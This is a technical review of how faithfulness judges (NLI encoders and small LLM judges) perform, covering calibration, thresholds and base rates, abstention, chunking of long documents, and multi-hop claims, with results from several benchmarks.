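Suppose a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album appeared. In 70% of runs, it concludes that the document supports the claim, and in the other 30% it makes a subtraction error and concludes the opposite. The probability of the verdict token may be 99% in every run, because the token only has to match the conclusion the judge has already written. That probability doesn't measure the uncertainty over which reasoning the judge would produce. Counting verdicts over many runs would recover the 70%.

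Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested this explanation on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question about common sense or content moderation. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the answers had a final-token probability above 99%, whether or not they were correct.

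They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite label. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict also had a probability close to 100%. The model should have been less certain, because the reasoning no longer matched the question. When it produces the final token, the model seems to copy the conclusion of the preceding text without evaluating it.

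Reasoning also narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities when it rates text on a scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Llama-3.1-8B rate answers from 1 to 9 and measured how widely its probabilities were spread across the ratings. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the spread on one benchmark was 0.101 without reasoning and 0.060 with it. Using the average rating instead of the most probable one raised accuracy by 7.1 points without reasoning but only 3.1 points with it, which suggests that reasoning had removed useful information.

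### Does fine-tuning make calibration worse?

Supervised fine-tuning on correct verdicts seems to improve calibration, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts leaves a model overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues trained each Qwen3 model both ways on 500 examples per task. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, the algorithm behind FaithLens. These are the calibration errors for the 8-billion-parameter model:

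| Test set | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation, same dataset as training | 17.3 points | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Content moderation, new dataset | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Common sense, same dataset as training | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Common sense, new dataset | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Calibration error is lower after reinforcement learning than before training, but mainly because the model became more accurate. On the first test set, the trained model gave the wrong verdict 11.2% of the time. If it had been 100% confident in every verdict, its calibration error would have been 11.2 points, and the measured error was 10.7.

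Some of the difference may come from reasoning rather than the training method, because the reinforcement-learning models reasoned before answering while the supervised models answered directly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers more direct evidence against reinforcement learning itself. During GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, even when its answers were wrong.

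Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence after reasoning and reduced the reward by the squared gap between that number and the outcome. For a stated confidence of 90%, the penalty is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Adding this penalty improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. Yaldiz and colleagues instead trained the final token towards equal probabilities whenever the verdict was wrong. This cut the 8-billion-parameter model's error on the first test set to 7.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

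None of these experiments used grounding data, but they suggest that FaithLens's final-token probability is probably overconfident. They also suggest that a judge fine-tuned to answer directly, without reinforcement learning, is a safer choice when a developer needs usable scores.

### Encoders and language models side by side

No published test seems to compare the calibration of a specialized encoder with that of a fine-tuned small LLM judge on the same human-labelled grounding data. Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on RAGTruth, but their main results are AUROC and F1 scores, not calibration error.

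Warr and colleagues made the closest comparison, in which models judged whether the findings in a cancer-scan report supported its conclusion. Encoders with 15 to 94 million parameters had calibration errors of about 3 points, compared with 8.5 to 18.5 points for three general language models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 80% to 98% of scores were below 10% or above 90%. The encoders were well calibrated despite such extreme scores because they were right about 95% of the time.

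This result favours encoders mostly because of how the models were trained, not because of their architecture. The researchers trained the encoders on reports from the same hospitals as the test, with the same kinds of artificial error, such as "left" changed to "right", but only prompted the language models. When they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model, its balanced accuracy rose to 94.4%, the same as that of the 15-million-parameter encoder. Its calibration might have improved too, but they report only its accuracy.

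*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that an NLI classifier and a language model judge had similar calibration errors, 36.8 and 39.2 points. Both errors were too high for either score to be used as a probability. The test is weak evidence about the two kinds of judge, because it had only 600 responses and the language model judge tended to give correct responses riskier scores than incorrect ones.

### When unsupported claims are rare

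Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if nearly all the claims it checks are supported. Suppose a judge is right on 77% of supported claims and 77% of unsupported ones, which is close to the best averages on LLM-AggreFact. If it checks 1,000 claims and 50 are unsupported, it catches about 38 of those 50 and wrongly flags about 218 of the 950 supported claims, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

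| Share of claims that are unsupported | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% |

The judge's balanced accuracy is 77% in every row, so a developer can't use a benchmark score to predict how many flags will be correct. The judge's acceptances are more dependable than its flags. In the example with 1,000 claims, about 98.5% of the claims it accepts are supported, compared with 95% of all claims before the check.

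Base rates affect F1 too. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B from Parchiev and colleagues ranked RAGTruth's answers about as well as its data descriptions, but its F1 was 71.4% on answers, almost 20 points lower than on data descriptions. Much of that gap is probably because data descriptions are flawed far more often.

A change in the base rate also breaks calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on a sample in which half the claims are unsupported, and the judge gives a new claim an 80% risk of being unsupported, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of claims in the live system are unsupported, the developer has to multiply those odds by 5/95, which gives 4 to 19, or a risk of about 17%. This correction assumes that only the proportions have changed and that unsupported claims are no easier or harder to detect.

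### Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

The best sample comes from the system that the judge will check, and people need to label it because another model's verdicts can't replace true labels. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that any estimate of calibration error made without true labels can be badly wrong in the worst case, even if it uses a second model as a judge.

Suppose a developer labels 400 randomly chosen claims and finds that 40 are unsupported. Missing an unsupported claim costs five times as much as a false alarm. The developer tries three thresholds:

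| Flag claims scoring below | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 40 | 72 of 360 | 77.5% | 5 × 10 + 72 = 122 |
| 20% | 24 of 40 | 29 of 360 | 76.0% | 5 × 16 + 29 = 109 |
| 5% | 16 of 40 | 7 of 360 | 69.0% | 5 × 24 + 7 = 127 |

A threshold of 50% gives the best balanced accuracy, but 20% gives the lowest total penalty for errors. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% accepts 49 more claims, only 6 of them unsupported. This adds 30 to the penalty for missed errors but avoids 43 false alarms.

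With calibrated scores, the developer could calculate the threshold directly. Flagging a claim is worthwhile when its risk of being unsupported is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, so the judge should flag claims scoring below 83%. Applying that rule to the raw scores here would flag many claims that are not worth checking, because claims scoring between 20% and 50% are supported 88% of the time.

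The 60% catch rate at the 20% threshold is estimated from only 40 unsupported claims, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The developer can improve the estimate by labelling extra low-scoring claims, where unsupported ones are more common, and weighting the results to restore the original proportions. The developer also needs a second labelled sample to test the chosen threshold, because it will look slightly better than it is on the sample used to choose it.

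Even a few labels can help if the original threshold is far off. Guo and colleagues set Jev's threshold with ten labelled cases per benchmark. This raised F1 where Jev had flagged too few cases, but lowered F1 by 2.5 points on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

### When to abstain

A system can send doubtful claims to a person or a larger model instead of acting on the judge's verdict. This makes sense when the expected cost of a wrong verdict is higher than the cost of a review. If a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a review, the system should send a claim for review whenever the judge's chance of being wrong is above 10%. Under this rule, a system with an overconfident judge would send almost no claims for review, because nearly all the judge's scores would imply a smaller chance of error. A developer who can't calibrate the scores can instead send a fixed share of claims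 for review, starting with the least certain, since this depends only on how the scores rank the claims.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled cases to choose the cut-off so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. When the judge is uncertain, the method searches the web for more evidence before it abstains. That step suits fact-checking but not grounding checks, where only the source document can support a claim.

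Parchiev and colleagues measured the benefit of abstaining in a system that answers questions from stored conversations. Without abstention, 62.4% of its answers were correct. They then withheld the 20% of answers judged least faithful to the retrieved text. Accuracy on the rest rose to 71.7% when the judge was a classifier on the answering model's internal vectors, and to 68.8% when it was GPT-5.4-mini. If every withheld answer had been wrong, accuracy would have reached 78.0%, so the classifier achieved about 60% of the possible gain and GPT-5.4-mini about 41%. Even a perfect grounding judge might not reach 78.0%, because an answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong.

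## What happens when the source document is long?

Most of the encoders described so far can process only about a page of text at once, so they judge a long document in pieces and combine the scores. They can then miss evidence that is split across pieces, and each extra piece is another chance to mistake an unsupported claim for a supported one. Judges that process the whole document avoid both problems, but many become less accurate as the document grows, and some stop giving usable verdicts.

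### Why encoders have an input limit

RoBERTa has a learned vector for each of 512 positions, so it can't process a 513th token. DeBERTa was trained on inputs of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, but it uses relative positions and can process somewhat longer inputs. Longer inputs also take more computation, because attention compares every pair of tokens. An input of 512 tokens has about 262,000 pairs, and one of 32,000 tokens has about a billion.

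Documents are often much longer than the 512-token limit. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, and some regulatory filings at more than 100,000. The simplest response is to cut off everything past the limit, but then a clause on page 12 is missing from the judge's input.

### SummaC's grid of sentence pairs

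*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that in early trials, NLI classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the training data, which mostly pairs one sentence with another. Classifiers can fail on short texts too. In the paper's main example, a classifier gave a 91% probability that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the document doesn't support the summary's last sentence.

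Their solution was to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. If E_ij is the entailment probability for document sentence i and summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then:

score = (1/N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

For each summary sentence, the method keeps the score of the document sentence that supports it best. It then averages these scores over the summary. This is the grid for the example:

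| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Document sentence 2 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Document sentence 3 | 43% | 99% | 0% |
| Document sentence 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Highest | 98% | 99% | 4% |

The average of the bottom row is 67%, so the whole summary would pass a 50% threshold even though the grid clearly shows that the third sentence lacks support. Without that sentence, the score would be 98.5%.

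### The average over claims

One unsupported sentence makes a summary unsupported, so a strict rule would take the lowest value in the bottom row, 4%, instead of the average. Averaging gets more lenient as the summary gets longer, because one unsupported sentence in ten can still leave a score of about 90%.

Averaging can still look good on benchmarks, because the people who labelled them may also have been lenient. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, and compared the average and the minimum of these verdicts with each summary's existing single label. The average correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

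HaluEval, one of the two clear cases, is little guide to human readers because its errors are synthetic. The other, AggreFact-Other, is more informative. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 unsupported. A minimum is also more sensitive to the judge's own mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues measured the models' error rates on 492 sentences and concluded that these errors couldn't explain the pattern.

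A system that gives each claim its own verdict doesn't need the average at all. The maximum over the document is harder to avoid.

### SummaC's learned version

A maximum depends on a single score, so one mistaken match can decide the result. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses all the scores in a column by counting how many fall into each of several equal ranges. With five ranges, the first column of the grid becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores are below 20%, one is between 40% and 60%, and one is above 80%. A small trained layer turns the counts into one score for the summary sentence, and the method averages the sentence scores as before.

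The real version uses 50 ranges, and 10,000 synthetic examples were enough to train it. On six sets of news summaries, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the version that uses the maximum. It had no advantage on LLM-AggreFact, where Lei and colleagues measured 69.8% for the learned version and 70.0% for the simpler one, both with tuned thresholds. The learned version may have trouble with documents much longer than its training examples, because a document with 300 sentences produces 300 counts per column and the layer's weights are suited to news articles with a few dozen sentences.

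### How large should the pieces be?

Single sentences are the smallest natural choice, but they often make sense only with their neighbours. Laban and colleagues tested larger pieces with two classifiers, one trained on MNLI alone and the other on MNLI and VitaminC. The table gives balanced accuracy for the version that uses the maximum, with the summary always split into sentences:

| Document pieces | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
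|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the document raised the MNLI classifier's score by up to 13.8 points. It did not help the classifier also trained on VitaminC, which scored highest on whole documents. Much of the apparent input-length problem is therefore a training problem, at least for news articles. Laban and colleagues still recommend splitting into single sentences, because small pieces worked well with both classifiers and the learned version did slightly better with them.

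AlignScore, whose training data is more varied, uses chunks of a few hundred tokens instead of single sentences. It keeps SummaC's rule of taking the maximum over the document and the average over the claim's sentences. FactCG follows the same approach. Its RoBERTa version uses chunks of about 400 tokens, which leaves room for the claim within RoBERTa's limit, and its DeBERTa and Flan-T5 versions use about 550. The cuts always fall between sentences. If D_1 to D_n are the chunks and M is the judge's score for a chunk and a claim c, then:

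score(D, c) = max(M(D_1, c), …, M(D_n, c))

Lei and colleagues list the fixed chunk size as a limitation, because the best size may vary by use, and suggest splitting the document where the topic changes. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) vary the amount of source text from claim to claim. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) proposes chunks that follow the document's sections and paragraphs. Both methods still combine scores from parts of a document.

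### When the evidence is in two chunks

Suppose a long biography gives George Harrison's birth date in its opening chapter and the date of his first solo album much later. A judge checks the claim that he was 25 when the album appeared, and produces these invented scores:

| Chunk | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | his birth in February 1943 | 6% |
| 2 | his school and first bands | 1% |
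| 3 | the album's release in November 1968 | 9% |

The highest score is 9%, so the judge rejects a supported claim. Each score is reasonable because neither date alone is enough to verify the claim. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since a false claim that he was 30 could get similar scores. Overlapping chunks help only when the two facts are close together in the document.

The problem also affects claims that don't involve arithmetic. A chunk may refer to "he" or "the company" when the name appears in an earlier chunk. This fits Godbole and Jia's finding that judges that split documents are biased against such claims.

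Splitting can cause the opposite error when a later passage qualifies an earlier one. One clause of a contract might allow either party to leave with 30 days' notice, and another, 20 pages later, might rule this out during the first year. The claim "Either party can leave at any time with 30 days' notice" matches the first clause, and taking the maximum score discards the low score from the second.

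### When there are many chunks

An unsupported claim passes if even one chunk gets a score above the threshold. If the chance of this is p for each chunk and the chunks are independent, the chance of at least one false match among n chunks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, the risk grows quickly:

| Chunks | Approximate document length, at 550 tokens per chunk | Chance of accepting an unsupported claim |
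|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 tokens | 2% |
| 5 | 2,750 tokens | 10% |
| 10 | 5,500 tokens | 18% |
| 20 | 11,000 tokens | 33% |
| 40 | 22,000 tokens | 55% |

A judge that looks reliable on single passages could therefore accept more than half of the unsupported claims about an ordinary contract. The real figure is probably lower, because many chunks concern unrelated subjects and are easy to rule out. Errors also overlap, since a claim that misleads the judge on one chunk is likely to mislead it on similar ones. But adding chunks never lowers the risk, because it can't lower the maximum score.

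To keep the overall risk at 2% with 40 independent chunks, the risk per chunk must be about 0.05%. That requires a much higher threshold, which would reject more supported claims. A threshold chosen on short documents is therefore likely to be too low for long ones. A system can also check fewer chunks by retrieving the most relevant ones first. Checking 5 chunks instead of 40 would cut the risk in this example from 55% to 10%, provided retrieval finds the right evidence.

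Chunk size affects both kinds of error. Larger chunks separate fewer related facts and give fewer chances of a false match, but they need an encoder that can use long inputs.

### Encoders with longer inputs

LettuceDetect can process most retrieved passages without splitting them because it builds on ModernBERT, which accepts up to about 8,000 tokens. Results on RAGTruth, its usual test set, don't show how well it handles long documents, because the longest document there has 2,632 tokens.

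Liu and colleagues extended a ModernBERT-style encoder to 32,000 tokens. Such encoders rotate each token's vectors by angles that grow with its position, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. In texts longer than those used in training, the slower rotations reach new angles. Liu and colleagues therefore divided these slower speeds by a scaling factor. With a factor of 4, these rotations give token 32,000 the angle that token 8,000 had before.

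The encoder also had to learn to use distant text. Encoders usually train by restoring hidden words, and they can often guess a hidden word from its neighbours. When Liu and colleagues trained on long documents in this way, the encoder lost its ability to use information more than about 1,000 tokens away. They made two changes:

- They hid words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half, so that looking back would help the encoder restore them.
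- They added a penalty, (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)², for moving each weight θ_i away from its original value θ_i*. F_i is larger for weights that matter more to what the encoder already knows, and λ sets the overall strength.

With these changes, the encoder could reliably retrieve information from up to about 2,000 tokens away, but it still had difficulty at distances of 4,000 tokens or more. Although it accepts inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, it could therefore fail to connect facts that are far apart in the input, such as the two dates in a long biography.

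Liu and colleagues then trained the encoder to label unsupported tokens in an answer. Each input contains the source document, the user's question and the answer, in that order, and only the answer's tokens count toward the training loss.

### Does the longer input help?

No existing test required such long inputs, so Liu and colleagues made one from stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote responses to them and inserted errors into half of the responses. The test has 337 automatically labeled examples, averaging about 17,500 tokens.

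| | 32,000-token encoder | 8,000-token encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Examples cut short | 0% | 95% |
| Errors found (recall) | 55% | 6% |
| F1 | 50% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to evidence the shorter encoder couldn't see, but truncation more likely removed the answer itself, which comes last in the input. A judge missing only evidence should find too many claims unsupported, and this one flagged hardly any of the errors. If the answer was cut, the 8,000-token encoder often had nothing to label, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether seeing the whole document helps.

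The test also did not include an encoder that splits the document into parts and takes the highest score among them. Liu and colleagues argue that such methods fail when evidence spans several sections. This is plausible, but they compared their encoder only with one that discards text. Their encoder missed 45% of the errors and, judging by its recall and F1, slightly more than half of what it flagged was supported.

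The encoder with the longer limit performs worse on short documents. On RAGTruth, the 32,000-token encoder had an F1 of 77.0% for whole responses, compared with 79.2% for LettuceDetect. The gap was wider for individual tokens, at 53.4% against 61.6%. A developer whose documents rarely exceed 8,000 tokens would probably do better with the encoder that has the shorter limit.

Speed is the design's clearest strength. The full encoder has 22 layers, but Liu and colleagues added small classifiers to some earlier layers so that it can stop sooner. Stopping after layer 16 kept 97% of the F1 for whole responses on validation data, and stopping after layer 11 kept 85%. These are the average times per example when the encoder processes eight at once:

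| Input length | All 22 layers | Stopping after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 2.1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 32 ms | 24 ms |
| 24,000 tokens | 63 ms | 47 ms |

A check takes less than a tenth of a second even at 24,000 tokens. The time doubles when the input grows by half, from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens, because the number of token pairs grows faster than the length of the text.

### TRIVIA+ by document length

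Small LLM judges can usually fit a whole document, so the main concern is how accurate they remain on long ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000 tokens, and developers can extend Qwen3-8B to a similar length by slowing the rotations in its position embeddings, as Liu and colleagues did with their encoder.

Chen and colleagues grouped their TRIVIA+ results by the length of the source document. The table compares the fine-tuned Mistral 7B with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

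| Document length | Unsupported answers | Mistral 7B, F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 40.0% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 36.6% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Over 5,000 characters | 27.8% | 50.4% | 62.1% |

Mistral's score falls by 22.1 points on the longest documents, and Claude's falls by 9.1. "Long" is relative here, since 5,000 characters is only about 1,250 tokens, although the longest document has 94,000.

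Part of the fall occurs because F1 depends on how common unsupported answers are, and they are less common among the long documents. Over the whole test, Claude caught about 82% of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged about 29% of supported ones. If those rates held at every length, its F1 would be 72.7% when 40.0% of answers are unsupported and 63.7% when 27.8% are. Chen and colleagues measured almost exactly this 9-point fall. Claude may therefore have judged answers based on long documents about as well as those based on short ones.

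The same calculation for Mistral also gives a fall of about 9 points, which leaves 13 unexplained. Mistral's training is a likely cause. Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the training examples, so the model had little or no practice with documents like the longest ones in the test. They also used the test data to choose a single threshold for all lengths, which may suit the short documents better.

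Chen and colleagues didn't run an NLI classifier on the source documents, so their results can't show how well encoders would handle long ones. They did include the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, but it compares an answer with other answers to the same question.

### Novels of up to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) tests much longer inputs. Its source documents are stretches of Chinese and English fiction with about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and the judge decides whether a summary of the stretch contains errors. Half of the 600 test summaries do. Some errors occurred naturally when language models wrote summaries, and others come from models that rewrote good summaries to include a particular kind of mistake. People revised the test set. The table gives balanced accuracy:

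| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 52.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on LongNovel | 71.5% | 54.2% | 21.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on LongNovel | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat, untuned | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |

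Llama scored near zero because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given, and the benchmark counts a missing verdict as wrong. It could accept 128,000 tokens, but that didn't ensure it could follow an instruction about them.

MiniCheck-7B's result is a warning about using a judge outside its training conditions. The test summaries are roughly 900 to 1,500 words long, whereas MiniCheck was trained mostly on single-sentence claims paired with short documents. If MiniCheck received each summary whole, as the other models did, both the claim and the document were far longer than anything in its training data. The result doesn't show how well it would judge the summaries one sentence at a time.

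A small judge can stay accurate at these lengths. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored between 76% and 80% at every length, level with GPT-5.2-chat, although its training examples were no longer than about 36,000 tokens. The two longest groups have only 100 summaries each, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same data, failed at 64,000 tokens, so the starting model mattered a great deal.

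Qwen's fine-tuned scores may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test sets contain the same kinds of rewritten error. When the training set included only ordinary model-written summaries, Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% at 16,000 tokens and 61.0% at 64,000. Adding the rewritten summaries raised these scores by about 19 points. These examples may have trained it to compare details more carefully, or to recognize the style of the inserted errors, as Mistral seems to have done on HaluEval.

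Some errors remained hard for every model to detect. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of cases where the summary changed the order of events. A judge can detect a wrong order only by comparing separate parts of the story, whereas a wrong number can conflict with a single sentence. Most models also did better when the summary came after the novel in the prompt instead of before it.

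### Whole documents or pieces?

*LongNovel* also tried splitting the task for two large models. The method cuts the summary into short segments, finds the matching part of the novel for each, and accepts the summary only if every segment passes. A segment that fails gets a second check against the full text. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Model | Length | Whole text | In segments |
|---|---|---|---|
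| GPT-5.2-chat | 64,000 | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100,000 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64,000 | 68.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 100,000 | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-5.2-chat but lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy to chance. *LongNovel* attributes the drop to errors that build up over many small decisions. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported segments, a faithful summary with 20 segments passes every check only 36% of the time. DeepSeek-v3 did better with longer segments, which fits this explanation. The matching parts of the novel were still long, at around 37,000 tokens per check for the 64,000-token texts, so the experiment is weak evidence about chunks of 550 tokens.

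No published test seems to compare an encoder that splits long documents with a small LLM judge that processes the same documents whole. *LongNovel* mentions SummaC and AlignScore but doesn't test them, and Liu and colleagues didn't test a small LLM judge.

The RefChecker study comes closest to a direct comparison on long documents. Hu and colleagues tested encoders and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on the same retrieved web documents, some of them thousands of tokens long. AlignScore, an encoder, had a macro-F1 of 50.4%, and the Mistral version trained with LoRA scored 50.3%. Two versions with classifiers on Mistral's internal vectors scored 51.3% and 47.6%. But Hu and colleagues split the documents for Mistral as well, because its training passages had fewer than 100 tokens. The results therefore don't test how well a small LLM judges when it can read the whole document, which might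 be its main advantage over an encoder.

A direct test would use human-labelled claims about documents of different lengths, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, with the same share of unsupported claims at each length. FactCG's encoder would judge the documents in chunks. A small LLM judge trained on the same claims would judge them twice, once in the same chunks and once whole. The difference between the LLM judge's two scores would show how much splitting hurts performance. Comparing the two models on the same chunks would show how much the results depend on the model.

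## What happens when the evidence is spread over several sentences?

A claim can be hard to check when the evidence for or against it is spread over several sentences, even if the document fits easily within the judge's input limit. Encoders often accept such a claim when part of the evidence is missing, and small LLM judges can make the same mistake. Training on documents with missing evidence helps both. Splitting the claim into single facts before checking it usually makes little difference.

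*MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, expects some airlines to say that many factors are out of their control, such as weather and labour problems. Another, Trippler, accepts this excuse for weather but not for labour. A model wrote in its summary that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree".

This summary contains four claims: airlines make the argument about weather, they make it about labour, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labour. The document doesn't support the third claim, since Trippler accepts the weather excuse. A judge that looked mainly for shared words would probably miss the error, because the interview mentions airlines, weather, labour and control. A judge has to check the two factors separately and read Trippler's remark as a reply to Lin's to catch it.

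Checking several facts is a different skill from combining several sentences. The claim "George Harrison was born in 1943 and released a solo album in 1968" contains two facts, which a judge can check one at a time. The claim that he was 25 when the album appeared contains one fact, but checking it requires both dates. Researchers call this second kind of claim multi-hop.

### How common are multi-hop claims?

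Lei and colleagues estimated the number of hops for supported claims in RAGTruth's responses. They used GPT-4o to list the relations in each document, such as "Holt & Sons built the Alder Bridge", and to select those that each claim depends on. The number of hops is the size of the largest group of selected relations connected by shared people, places or things.

| Hops | Data descriptions | Summaries | Answers | MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples |
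|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 or more | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 6.4% |

About 57% of the claims in data descriptions and summaries have at least two hops, as do 49% of those in answers. The share is only 29% in MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples, but Lei and colleagues didn't count hops in its claim-to-document examples, where GPT-4 was told to make each fact depend on two sentences. MiniCheck's full training set may therefore be closer to real claims than the table suggests.

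The count is also only a rough measure of how many claims require a judge to combine evidence. The facts about Harrison's birth and album would count as two hops because both are about him, even though a judge can check them separately. Two relations can also appear in the same sentence. But Lei and colleagues note that their method can miss inferences, such as concluding that a shop opens two days a week from a document that lists it as open on Monday and on Tuesday.

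### Removing one needed sentence

A judge can accept a supported claim without combining the evidence for it. To test for this, Lei and colleagues used WiCE, whose annotators marked the sets of sentences that are enough to support each claim. They kept supported claims that need more than one sentence of evidence, then made a second version of each document by deleting evidence so that every set was incomplete. For each claim, a judge passes if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it with the reduced one.

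| Judge | Accepted with the full document | Accepted with both documents | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (RoBERTa) | 76% | 62% | 13.9% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 71% | 47% | 24.4% |
| FactCG-RoBERTa | 45% | 21% | 24.4% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 70% | 44% | 26.5% |
| FactCG-DBT | 76% | 42% | 33.9% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 78% | 49% | 28.9% |
| FactCG-FT5 | 71% | 39% | 32.3% |

The two middle columns are calculated from the pass rates and the share of accepted claims that passed, both of which Lei and colleagues report.

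Even the best judge failed about two thirds of the pairs. A judge that guessed at random on each document would pass 25% of them, but it would also get both documents wrong in another 25%, which a real judge should rarely do.

When a needed sentence was removed from the document, AlignScore still accepted about four in five of the claims it had accepted before. Deleting one sentence leaves most of the claim's wording in the document, so a judge that relied on shared words would behave this way. The result fits Godbole and Jia's finding that judges depend heavily on such overlap, but it doesn't prove that overlap is the cause. The document may repeat the deleted fact in a sentence that the annotators didn't mark, or the encoder may have learned the fact in training, since WiCE's claims come from Wikipedia. A failed pair also doesn't show whether the judge had trouble combining two sentences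 or overlooked one part of a longer claim.

Further training on 14,000 synthetic examples, many with evidence missing, turned AlignScore into MiniCheck-RoBERTa and raised its pass rate from 13.9% to 24.4%. Training on FactCG's multi-hop data, described earlier, raised DeBERTa's pass rate from 26.5% to 33.9% but didn't raise RoBERTa's. FactCG-RoBERTa accepted fewer claims than MiniCheck-RoBERTa with either document, so it was stricter but no better at noticing the missing sentence.

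The test included no small LLM judge, so it can't show whether one would pass more pairs.

### CoverBench and HoVer

The best evidence about small LLM judges comes from HoVer, whose claims combine information from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which draws on nine datasets and includes tables and other structured data. When Seo and colleagues tested ClearCheck on ClearFacts, multi-hop training helped most on these two sets.

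The table compares those macro-F1 scores with those of two large models, Llama-3.1-405B (ClearCheck's teacher) and OpenAI's o1, which both had worked examples in their prompts.

| Judge | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ANLI | 58.5% | 75.6% |
| ClearCheck | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with examples | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| o1, with examples | 75.1% | 85.3% |

Training on the multi-hop data closed more than half of the gap to o1 on HoVer and almost half on CoverBench. ClearCheck nearly matched its much larger Llama teacher model on HoVer. It was 8 points behind that model on CoverBench, perhaps because its training claims came from Wikipedia text, which resembles HoVer's articles more than CoverBench's tables. An appendix to the study reports somewhat different scores for the same judges, but ClearCheck trails o1 by similar amounts there.

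Written reasoning made little difference to ClearCheck on these claims, though it might be expected to help most here because a judge can write down one fact before looking for the next. In the appendix, ClearCheck scored 84.3% on HoVer with reasoning and 83.9% without it. On CoverBench, it scored 67.9% with reasoning and 69.0% without it. ClearCheck seems able to make many of the connections between facts without writing out the steps.

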